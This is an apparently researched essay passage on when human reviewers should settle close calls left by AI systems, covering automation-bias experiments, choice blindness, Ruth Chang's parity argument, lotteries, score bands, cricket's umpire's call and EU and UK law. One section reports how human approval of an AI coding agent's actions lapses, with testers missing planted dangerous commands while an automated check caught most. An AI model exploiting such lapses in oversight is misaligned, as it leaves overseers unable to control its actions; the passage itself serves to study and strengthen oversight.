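Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, did this with 210 pairs of photographs. Each pair carried an on-screen label of "same", "different" or "unresolved", as if from an automated passport gate. The labels were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the remaining 20%. Every pair appeared with each kind of label for different participants, so the pairs with wrong labels were no harder than the others. These are the results when the researchers told 30 students that some labels were wrong and asked them to check each pair carefully:

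| Label | Correct when the photos showed one person | Correct when they showed two people |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 85% | 70% |
| "Unresolved" | 74% | 69% |
| Wrong | 66% | 48% |

Telling people to ignore the labels reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one experiment with that instruction, accuracy was still 8 or 9 points lower with wrong labels than with right ones. In another, the researchers built up trust by showing no wrong labels in the first two-thirds of the test. When wrong labels appeared in the final third, the gap was 25 points for photos of the same person and 39 for photos of different people. The 39-point figure is uncertain because each of the 30 participants saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people.

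A colleague's opinion can have the same effect as a machine's. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers rated how similar two faces were. An earlier verdict influenced their ratings whether the researchers attributed it to a computer or a person. Replacing the software's suggestion with a first reviewer's therefore does not make the second reviewer independent.

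This kind of influence is strongest when the evidence is weak. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own past judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. It also cites research in which irrelevant case details swayed examiners more on difficult prints than on easy ones. A reviewer who handles only close calls will see only difficult cases.

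A confidence score can change how people see the options without changing which one they choose. Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 members of the public a suspect's photograph beside three candidates, with confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 assigned at random. People rated the candidate with the highest score as looking most like the suspect, but when they had to name the culprit, they picked the three about equally often. In a second task, which gave the candidates random details about their pasts, people most often picked whoever supposedly had a record of similar crimes. Displaying a criminal record on a review screen may therefore do more harm than displaying the software's score.

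#### Doctors and a failing AI

Automation bias also affects experts working in their own field. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong advice in 33–48% of cases. A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether doctors would notice an AI getting steadily worse. According to the consultant Mark Neely's account, *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero.

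The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had deteriorated, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. At the start, they would have done better to copy the AI. At the end, when every suggestion was wrong, they still gave the right answer more often than not, so they were hardly following it blindly, but they failed to notice the pattern and stop relying on the AI. The researchers had also mismatched the sounds and images in the final stage, which may itself have confused people.

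One group of physicians had to give an answer before seeing the AI's. This common remedy for automation bias, known as cognitive forcing, did not improve performance. In the final stage, that group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. An early answer stops being independent once the reviewer is allowed to change it, and a physician who is unsure about a faint murmur may have little reason to stick to a first guess.

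Neely notes that 38% of the participants were still in training and that real systems seldom fail so abruptly. The AI in the trial also gave wrong answers confidently, rather than saying it could not decide. The trial's most useful lesson for selective review is that if a system becomes unreliable without becoming less confident, reviewers may not notice, even when they see its output on the cases it does not defer.

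### Telling the reviewer that the machine was unsure

A system that defers a case could show its best guess, show only that it was unsure, or show nothing. Bondi, Koster and colleagues compared these choices in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), using photographs from wildlife cameras. People were significantly more accurate when told that the AI had deferred an image but not what it had predicted. Showing the prediction kept their judgments too close to it.

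When a system is 51% sure of one answer, its prediction is barely better than a coin flip, but a reviewer who sees only the answer may give it much more weight than that. Telling the reviewer that the system was unsure is accurate and encourages a careful look. Showing "51% to 49%" might do no harm if the probabilities are calibrated and the reviewer knows how to use them, but showing the answer alone almost certainly would.

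Fysh and Bindemann's "unresolved" label gives some support to withholding the verdict. In the table above, people who saw that label correctly judged 69% of the pairs that showed two people, almost as many as with a right label and far more than with a wrong one. But they were still not good at the task. Across the three experiments, they correctly judged 74–88% of the unresolved pairs that showed one person and only 40–69% of those that showed two. At a border, mistaking two people for one would let an impostor through. The study also had no group without labels, so it cannot show whether "unresolved" was better than no label.

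A reviewer's accuracy can also depend on which other cases the system defers. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first looked at which cases three common deferral methods send to people. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred a tenth of the test images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare class. In other experiments, making a class rarer in the training data increased its share of the deferred cases, sometimes to about 90%.

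They then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as "smooth" or "non-smooth". The images came from those that a deferral method had passed on. For some participants, half of the images were smooth, while for others 90% or 10% were. The same kind of image became harder to recognise when there were more of them:

| Share of smooth galaxies | Smooth galaxies correctly classified |
|---|---|
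| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% |

The same thing happened with non-smooth galaxies when those were in the majority. Airport security screeners do the reverse and tend to miss rare items. Pesenti and colleagues think that people expected a mixture and grew suspicious after giving the same answer many times in a row. Students do something similar in multiple-choice exams when the right answer is "B" five times running. In the uneven groups, the longer the run of identical answers, the more likely people were to be wrong when they switched.

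The explanation is tentative because it rests on an exploratory analysis. The participants were members of the public who got no feedback, and the researchers had removed images on which the original volunteers agreed less than 60% of the time, so the closest calls were missing. Still, the researchers suggest a remedy that takes almost no effort, which is to tell reviewers that the deferred cases may be mostly of one kind. Without that warning, a radiologist who has just marked twelve scans in a row as abnormal may clear the thirteenth because a normal one seems due.

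The results also create a problem for learning to defer. A deferral rule is trained on records of how well people judged one mix of cases, but using the rule changes the mix they see. If that change affects their accuracy, the records no longer show how well they judge the cases they receive.

### Approving by habit

Reviewers can also stop checking requests altogether. Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked its user to approve individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone does not prove that they were careless, because most of the actions were probably safe.

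Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline over a session.

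People caught only six commands that the automated check allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, but neither fact easily explains such a large gap between the people and the automated check.

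This experiment tested routine approval, so it is weak evidence about how people judge close calls. The planted commands were plainly dangerous, and the testers missed them because they had stopped reading carefully, presumably after a long run of harmless requests. A person who receives only a few selected cases, and knows that each one is doubtful, has more reason to pay attention. Another figure in the same Anthropic report is consistent with this: users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval. A plan is a bigger decision than a single command, and people seem to take it more seriously.

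Anthropic's new default resembles selective review. The automated check approves or blocks each action, and the user normally hears about an action only if Claude asks for permission after a block or cannot make progress. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval. Fewer requests should help people concentrate on the remaining ones, but sending them the wrong range of cases could bring the habit back. For example, a clinic that defers half of its scans, most of them obviously normal, will train its radiologists to expect normal scans.

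Haste causes a similar problem. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people relied on the machine more when they had less time. A time limit can stop reviewers from wasting effort on near-equal options, but if it is too short, they may just accept the machine's suggestion.

### Reasons people give for choices they did not make

Organisations often ask reviewers to write down why they chose one option. Experiments on choice blindness suggest that these reasons can be unreliable, even when the reviewer is sincere.

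In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it, but in some trials used a card trick to give them the other photograph. People noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. When they did not notice, they explained why they had preferred the face in front of them, sometimes mentioning features that the face they had chosen did not have.

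People can also fail to notice when their stated moral opinions have been reversed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had people rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper form, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had first marked.

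A reviewer who picks the programmer over the manager could therefore give an equally convincing explanation if the form had wrongly recorded the manager as their choice. The explanation may still be a good argument for hiring that person, but it is weak evidence that the reviewer weighed those considerations before deciding, or that a second reviewer would reach the same result. The experiments used quick judgments with little at stake, so they probably exaggerate how easily someone could fool a panel that had spent an afternoon on two candidates.

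The closer the options are, the easier it is to find good reasons for choosing either. Suppose a hiring panel rejects an applicant and a tribunal later asks why. The panel could truthfully say that she had less management experience than her rival, but it might have hired her instead and cited her rival's weaker technical skills. The written reason would not show that the decision could have gone either way.

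Notes that a reviewer makes before choosing are more informative. In the Mayfield case, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought that the examiner would probably have avoided inventing details if he had first recorded what he could clearly see in the Madrid print. The remedy that failed in the heart-sound trial was different because it asked physicians for an early verdict. Recorded observations give the reviewer something to check a later verdict against, rather than another opinion to defend or abandon.

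### When human review helps

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, which statisticians would call a small effect.

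Combining people with an AI tended to improve on both when the people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reasonable explanation is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when the AI's suggestion is bad. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text or images.

These results do not show whether selective review works, because in nearly all the experiments a person made the final decision on every case after seeing the AI's contribution. With selective review, the person decides only some of the cases, so its value depends on whether the person or the AI is better at those. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of 900 easy cases and 55% of 100 close ones, while a reviewer is right on 90% and 70%. Sending only the close cases to the reviewer would give 925 correct decisions, compared with 910 for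 the AI alone and 880 for the reviewer alone.

| Who decides | Easy cases right | Close cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 855 | 55 | 910 |
| Reviewer alone | 810 | 70 | 880 |
| AI on easy cases, reviewer on close ones | 855 | 70 | 925 |

Dividing the cases between the AI and the reviewer works better than leaving them all to either one, even though the AI is better overall and the meta-analysis might lead a manager to expect a reviewer to do harm. The division works only because the reviewer in this example is better at close calls, which the passport officers might not have been. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hemmer and colleagues in which people felt more capable and more satisfied when they worked on cases an AI had actually delegated than on cases chosen at random. This is some evidence that people do well with deferred cases, though people who feel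 capable may still judge wrongly.

The safety net alerts in the German breast-screening study are a more solid example. Radiologists accepted about half of them, which led to 204 extra cancer diagnoses, so they were evidently not just following the software. But the software had classified those scans with high confidence. The alerts therefore show that people can use a machine's advice well, but not whether they can settle cases the machine could not.

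*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives perhaps the best evidence of people resisting bad scores in real work. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used software that estimated the risk to a child to help them decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

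The staff's decisions changed when the county introduced the software, so they were not ignoring it. They could resist its wrong scores because they had heard what the caller said about the child, while the software calculated risk from administrative records. A passport officer who looks at the same two photographs as the software has no such extra evidence.

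## Whether a person, a coin or a default should settle the choice

The hotline staff could correct a wrong risk score because they had heard the caller. When nobody has extra evidence, an organisation can settle a close call with less effort by tossing a coin or adopting a default, such as leaving an earlier decision in place, than by asking a person. Many philosophers think these methods are reasonable when nothing favours either option. Chang argues that only a human commitment can properly settle some close calls, and that a coin or a default doesn't provide one.

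### The case for picking

In a 1977 paper, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing, which is taking an option because you prefer it, from picking, which is taking one when you have no preference. A shopper may choose tomato soup over mushroom and then pick one of the identical tins on the shelf.

Some earlier philosophers denied that anyone could choose between options without a reason to prefer one. In the puzzle of Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey stands between two equal bales of hay and has no reason to prefer either. Leibniz thought that some unnoticed reason must always decide the choice. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, replies that a shopper could know the weight of two tins to any number of decimal places and still find a perfect match, or simply stop caring. Champagne thinks the word "rational" doesn't apply to picking, while *What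 can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?* (2012) defends picking as perfectly reasonable. This disagreement matters little in practice, because the donkey has an excellent reason to eat one of the bales even though it has no reason to start with the left one.

Picking also saves effort, because it takes little thought at any stage. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, suggest that rational people try to minimise the combined burden of making decisions and making mistakes. Delegation spares the person who delegates but moves the thinking to someone else. Human review is a form of delegation, so the reviewer has to do that thinking.

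For the shipping company's most predictable ties, a £2 review could save at most 40p. Tossing a coin between the carriers would cost almost nothing, and the parcels could leave at once.

A coin may also be fairer than a person, because people rarely pick at random. Champagne notes that companies pay for conspicuous places on supermarket shelves. An accent or a shared hobby may similarly sway a manager who cannot separate two applicants on merit. Given 1,000 pairs of equally good candidates, each with one man and one woman, a manager who slightly favours men, picking them 60% of the time, would hire 600 men and 400 women. Tossing a coin would usually result in hiring between 470 and 530 of each.

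This case for picking holds only if the options are equal or no evidence that could reasonably be gathered separates them. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit observe that people may also pick when the stakes are enormous, because they do not want to be responsible for the result. If a hospital tossed a coin between two treatments to avoid blame, when another test might show which was better, it could not defend the toss as a shopper could defend picking either of two identical soup tins.

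### Chang's argument for human commitment

Chang accepts that a coin will do for many close calls, but not for all of them. Her argument has four steps:

1. Some close calls are between options that are on a par.
2. It is never intrinsically permissible to settle such a choice by tossing a coin. "Intrinsically" means on the basis of how the options compare, as opposed to an outside consideration such as saving time.
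3. Only an actual human commitment can create a reason to take one of the options.
4. A machine that makes choices for people should therefore recognise these cases, stop and wait for a person.

Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, retell Chang's example of someone torn between becoming a philosopher and a trapeze artist. After weighing every reason, this person could toss a coin, go through the reasons again, or make a secret love of sequins count as a reason to join the circus. Chang calls this last kind of reason voluntarist because an act of will creates it.

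People can also drift into an option without committing to it. In a 2025 talk reported in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang gave the example of drifting into a relationship. She said a machine could predict which option someone would commit to, but could not make the commitment for them. Chang (2021) explains in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* that watching what people did in the past is not enough either, because people create some of their values as they choose.

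Chang has started to turn this into software. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project that uses simplified models. In the project, a recruitment system would flag hard choices to the hiring committee. The committee would say which values matter most, and its answer would also shape how the algorithm handles later cases.

#### Which close calls the argument covers

The argument applies only to parity. Chang allows a coin when people are uncertain which option is better, when the options are incomparable or when the difficulty comes from a vague concept. If Broome is right that hard cases are vague cases, a machine could settle them with a coin by Chang's own standards. A designer who accepts parity still needs a system that can distinguish it from the other three cases, and Chang's project is an early attempt to build one. Until then, the designer must either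 send people many choices that a coin could settle or let a coin settle some that Chang would reserve for people.

Chang allows people to toss a coin under uncertainty, but this also needs a limit. She compares an uncertain choice to one between two black boxes. If one box holds £1 more on average, a coin will pick the worse box half the time. And if someone can easily look inside, they should do so first. Chang presumably has in mind choices where the available information favours neither option and nobody can get more.

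Software that always produces a winner can hide whether the options were equal, uncertain or on a par. Swanepoel and Corks describe systems in which several neural networks vote on a decision, such as whether a tumour is cancerous. With two possible answers, an odd number of networks prevents a tie. A vote of four to three therefore produces an answer, but a reviewer can't tell from it which of the three cases applied.

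#### What is wrong with a coin

Wang objects that some hard choices are trivial. A traveller may be torn between Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings, and a small discount on either may not settle the choice. Wang thinks tossing a coin is entirely appropriate here. Chang cannot reply that parity arises only in important choices, because one of her own examples, in the Cherwell interview *Ruth Chang*, is a choice between chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream.

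She could reply that the traveller may toss a coin for an extrinsic reason, to avoid wasting an evening. This would preserve her claim that tossing a coin is never intrinsically permissible, but weaken her conclusion. If saving an evening can justify a coin toss, saving a committee a month of meetings might too. The machine would then need to stop only when a commitment was worth more than the time it took.

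The value of a commitment depends on who makes it. In the Cherwell interview, Chang accepts that it would not be irrational to take either of two options on a par, and says only that drifting "would be a shame". She compares leaving such choices to AI with letting one's parents choose one's career and spouse. Their choices might be perfectly good, but the child would miss the chance to become a person of their own making.

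Chang's argument is persuasive about careers and marriages, but much less so about the tenth interview place at a company, because the applicants gain nothing from the panel's self-expression. An applicant might well prefer a coin to a panel that decides what it values after seeing who would benefit. Chang could answer that organisations also shape themselves by their choices. A hospital that commits to treating the sickest patients first becomes a different hospital. But it makes that commitment when it sets its policy, and does not need to repeat it for every pair of patients.

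#### Whether a person must commit each time

In *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, Stone (2014) distinguishes four ways to decide when reasons do not single out an option: picking, randomising, deferring and judging. A sceptic could say that creating a reason by an act of will belongs on this list, because choosing the circus for its sequins, when nothing favoured it before, looks as arbitrary as tossing a coin.

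Chang answers that a commitment changes the person who makes it. Someone who has committed to the circus has reasons that a coin could not have given them, and those reasons still matter later. This suggests a rough test for a hiring panel. If the panel favours management experience in March and technical skill in April, although the team's needs have not changed, it has committed to neither and could just as well have tossed a coin.

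However, if a commitment has to last, a panel can also make it in advance. Suppose it decides in January that management will count for 60% of the score and technical skill for 40%. A programmer with 9 for technical skill and 5 for management then scores 6.6, and a manager with the opposite marks scores 7.4. The software can use these weights all year without stopping for human review. Chang could object that people's values change and that a general formula is different from standing behind a particular person. This may justify reconsidering the weights from time to time, but it hardly justifies interrupting every decision.

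Several of Chang's critics agree that machines cannot make such commitments. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that her proposal does not apply to choices made by robots. Wang points out that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its own objectives as freely as people revise theirs, and that building such an agent could be dangerous because its new objectives might conflict with people's. But Wang also lists arbitrary picking as an alternative to asking a person, so a machine that cannot commit does not necessarily have to ask.

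AI could help a person commit without taking over the decision. Villiger suggests that talking to an AI system can prompt people to reflect and so help them create new reasons of their own. But this influence can also be harmful. Villiger describes how a film recommender can keep suggesting one type of film until viewers come to like it, which makes its predictions more accurate by changing the viewers. A career adviser that worked this way could steer people into a choice and leave them convinced that they had committed freely.

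#### When there is no time to ask

A self-driving car might face many hard choices on a single journey. Wang argues that handing them all to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and create serious safety hazards. High-speed trading has the same problem. Wang adds that people have long let ordinary software make decisions without expecting it to recognise hard choices, although AI systems are often more general and less closely supervised.

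Chang could reply that people can make the commitment before the journey. Engineers already set the weights a car gives to safety, comfort and progress. According to Wang, they tune these weights until the car drives reliably, and nobody claims the result is a defensible ethical judgment. Chang could ask a manufacturer or regulator to make that judgment openly. In her 2021 article she was stricter, arguing that if AI cannot respect human values, people should use it as a tool and not let it make their decisions at all, which would mean doing without the self-driving car.

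Asking a person does not guarantee a commitment either. Claude Code users approved nearly all of its permission requests, and someone who clicks through a list of hard choices in the same way is drifting rather than committing. Chang's argument is therefore most convincing for choices that shape the chooser's own life or determine which values an organisation should adopt. It gives a reviewer with a queue of similar cases little reason to agonise over each one.

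### The same tie-break, thousands of times

A tie-break that is harmless in one case can do harm when a system repeats it. Suppose recruitment software settles every tie in favour of whoever applied first. In a single case, this seems as good as a coin toss. Over thousands of cases, it favours people who are free the day a job is advertised, so carers and shift workers will keep losing.

The problem is greater when many employers use the same software. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions are not usually a special moral concern, but that they become one when the same algorithm, or several based on the same data, arbitrarily exclude a person from a broad range of opportunities.

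Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people apply to the same ten employers, each of which can hire half of them. Each employer could hold its own lottery, or all ten could use software that breaks ties by the same fixed rule.

| | Ten separate lotteries | One shared tie-break |
|---|---|---|
| Total job offers | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| People with no offers | About 1 | 500 |
| People with ten offers | About 1 | 500 |

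No employer treats its applicants worse in the second column than in the first, and the average applicant gets five offers in both. But with the shared tie-break, half of the applicants get no offers at all, and no employer could give them a reason for it.

Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson go further in their 2024 paper *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They argue that several people can have a claim to the same scarce good, and that fairness often requires giving each of them a chance. A strict ranking gives the person just below the cut-off no chance, however weak the evidence that they belong there.

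Lotteries sacrifice quality whenever the scores contain useful information. If one carrier is better by an average of £10 per consignment, tossing a coin loses an average of £5 per consignment compared with following the software. The loss is small when the options are nearly equal and zero when they tie exactly, so an organisation can limit the lottery to close calls. It can also weight the draw, for example by giving a slightly stronger applicant a 60% chance.

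An employer might also say that it owes applicants a fair decision but is not responsible for what nine other employers do. That seems right for an employer acting alone, which may not know which software the others use. The software vendor does know, and could run a separate draw for each client at almost no expense.

Randomising has drawbacks. If a benefits office tossed a coin every month for a borderline claimant, it would rarely refuse the same person all year, but the claimant could not plan how to pay the rent. Continuing the payments by default until clear evidence justified stopping them would serve that person better. An applicant could also defeat a lottery by reapplying until they won, so the organisation should record each draw and let it stand. A lottery among close calls would not help people whom a biased score always places well below the cut-off.

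Wang raises a different worry, that randomising partly releases decision-makers from accountability because the result no longer depends on their judgement. The organisation should still have to answer for choosing to hold a lottery and for its rule about who could enter.

Human reviewers would break up the pattern only if they judged independently. Ten hiring managers who see the same software ranking before they decide may all favour the same person. Chang's proposal has a similar weakness, because if many employers share an algorithm that includes a committee's commitment to management experience, good programmers will lose every close decision. They would at least lose for a reason that someone could state and challenge, which is better than losing because of the time of day they applied.

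### A lottery, a score band and a standing decision

Three existing arrangements settle close calls without always requiring another judgment on the merits. A Swiss research funder holds a lottery, some employers group similar test scores into bands, and in cricket the umpire's original decision stands.

| Arrangement | What counts as close | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss research grants | The range of plausible ranks for a proposal includes the funding line | A lottery |
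| Score bands in hiring | The gap to the top score could be measurement error | Another criterion, or a random draw |
| Umpire's call in cricket | Ball-tracking does not clearly contradict the umpire | The umpire's original decision |

#### Grant proposals

The Swiss National Science Foundation tried its lottery on fellowships for young researchers, and in 2021 allowed it across its funding schemes. Rachel Heyard, Manuela Ott and colleagues describe the method in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2022). Experts score the proposals, and a statistical model estimates each proposal's rank, with a range that reflects the uncertainty. The budget determines a provisional funding line. The foundation funds proposals whose whole range is above the line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and enters those whose ranges cross it in the lottery.

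For example, if the foundation has money for 30 proposals, 24 might be clearly above the funding line and another 12 too close to it to separate. The foundation would fund the 24 and choose six of the 12 by lottery. Experts have already judged every proposal, so the lottery replaces only further argument about which of the 12 are slightly better.

Heyard and colleagues demonstrate the method on two funding schemes and argue that it could reduce bias, but they do not show that it leads the foundation to fund better research. If the foundation uses a wider range, more proposals go to the lottery. A proposal can have a wide range because the experts disagree about it. If they disagree about whether an experiment would work, one more specialist might settle the question, so a lottery would be premature. If they agree on the facts but differ over whether to value originality or reliability, Chang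 would want the foundation to commit to one of those values.

#### Test scores

Employers who use score bands treat applicants as tied if the gap between their test scores could easily be due to measurement error. Wayne Cascio and colleagues set out the approach in a 1991 paper. The calculation starts from the test's reliability, *r*, which measures how consistent its scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the usual width of the band is:

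1.96 × *s* × √(2(1 − *r*))

With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, the band is about 8.8 points wide. If the top applicant scored 95, everyone who scored at least 86.2 counts as tied, and the employer can choose among them by experience, by interview or at random. In some versions, the band slides down once the employer has hired the top scorer.

The psychologist Frank Schmidt replied in the same year that all such procedures are logically flawed. The band moves the arbitrary cutoff but does not remove it. An applicant who scores 87 is treated as equal to one who scores 95, while an applicant who scores 86 is excluded, although 86 and 87 are far harder to tell apart than 87 and 95.

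Treating everyone in the band as tied also discards information. Suppose two applicants score 95 and 87. If scores and errors follow bell curves, the higher scorer has about a 95% chance of being better at what the test measures.

Defenders of bands can answer that employers care about job performance, not test scores. If test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with job performance, the chance that the higher scorer will do the job better is only about 63%. That leaves plenty of room for other evidence, such as an interview or a work sample. But the higher scorer is still more likely to do better, so an employer who picks at random from the whole band will on average hire slightly worse people than one who follows the scores.

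The dispute was also about race. Some American employers adopted bands because they hired few black and Hispanic applicants when they ranked strictly by test score. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned adjusting test scores by race, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let San Francisco use bands for police promotions and consider race as one factor within them. Much of the argument over whether two scores were "really" tied was therefore about what the employer could use to break the tie. An employer that uses a band should state openly how it breaks ties, since that is the contested choice.

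#### Umpire's call

In cricket, a batter can be out "leg before wicket" if the ball hits their body and would otherwise have hit the stumps. The umpire decides at once, and players can then ask for a review, in which ball-tracking software projects where the ball would have gone. If the umpire said "not out", the projection must show at least half of the ball hitting the stumps to reverse the decision. If the umpire said "out", it must show the ball missing them completely. When the ball would only have clipped the stumps, the original decision stands either way, a result players call "umpire's call".

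Two identical deliveries can therefore have opposite results. India's captain, Virat Kohli, complained in 2021 that the rule was confusing and that the batter should be out if the ball would have hit the stumps at all. The International Cricket Council's cricket committee kept the rule that year. It reasoned that reviews exist to correct clear errors while leaving the umpire in charge, and that the ball's path after it hits the batter is only a prediction.

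Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit would call this a presumption, an assumption people act on until someone produces strong enough evidence against it. It is quick because nobody has to judge the close call again. It also has an advantage over a coin toss because the umpire's original decision is independent evidence, made by watching the ball without seeing the software's answer.

The umpire's call may still be too weak as evidence to justify letting it stand. Suppose the software gives a 70% chance that the ball would have hit the stumps, and umpires judge 60% of such balls correctly. If the umpire said "not out", the chance of a hit falls only to 61%, so "not out" is still probably wrong. The rule makes sense if correcting clear mistakes and keeping the game moving matter more than getting the most decisions right. A hospital would need a better reason to let a doctor's first impression stand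 in the same circumstances.

Cricket once used a similar default for doubtful catches. The on-field umpires gave a provisional verdict, called a soft signal, and the television umpire could overturn it only with conclusive evidence. But an umpire far from the fielder may be unable to see whether the ball touched the grass, so a guess could stand by default. The International Cricket Council abolished the soft signal in 2023 and left the decision to the television umpire.

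## What counts as a real review and how to measure one

When an AI decision seriously affects someone, European and British law may entitle that person to a human reviewer who can change it, so an organisation can't always settle close calls with a coin toss or a default. The rules list abilities the reviewer must have, but they don't set a minimum accuracy.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. These include many systems used in recruitment. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override that output in any particular case and stop the system. Article 14 does not require a person to look at every decision.

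These duties do not apply yet. An amending EU regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already regulate. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk and leave advice on meeting the requirements to later guidelines.

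Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) notes that even when an exception applies, the organisation must protect the people affected, and that two of the three exceptions explicitly require a chance to contest the decision with a human.

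The clearest recent example of enforcement came in August 2026, when the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low ratings. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that the regulator found no meaningful human involvement in these decisions. Uber has appealed.

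Having someone click "approve" may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* concludes that routine approval of a system's recommendations is unlikely to count as human intervention.

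The UK changed its own version of the GDPR on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. A decision is now "solely automated" if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, explains this phrase in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

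- assess the decision before it takes effect
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the authority and discretion to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- consider the relevant data.

The ICO applies these criteria to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

#### Cases outside the deferral band

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study of selective review in which hiring software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person made the final click.

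A company that deferred only its amber candidates to human reviewers would create the same situation deliberately. Candidates outside the band would get solely automated decisions, so the company would have to tell them about the automation and give them a way to get human review. Choosing the limits of the band does not count as human involvement either, because the ICO considers the design stage too early to influence a specific outcome.

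The UK rules are stricter for health data. A significant decision based on such data can be solely automated only with explicit consent or under one of a few other legal conditions. A British screening programme that let software clear low-risk scans alone, as in the Malmö simulation, would probably have to meet one of these conditions.

#### No separate rule for close calls

None of these laws has separate rules for close calls. Who gets human review depends mainly on how much is at stake for the person. A benefits claimant whom software rejects by a wide margin has the same right to review as one it rejects narrowly, even though review may be far more valuable in the narrow case.

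Article 14 comes closest in its extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control. The rule applies whether the software found one obvious match or two near-identical faces. It also doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first one's answer, which matters because regard for a colleague can bias a second check, as in the Mayfield case.

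The closest thing to official advice on close calls is a 2019 ICO blog post. According to Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems*, it suggested attaching a confidence score to each output, which could show a reviewer that a case needed more human involvement. Newer guidance on AI agents is again based on consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action an agent takes, and recommends using risk, reversibility and sensitivity to choose the points where humans decide.

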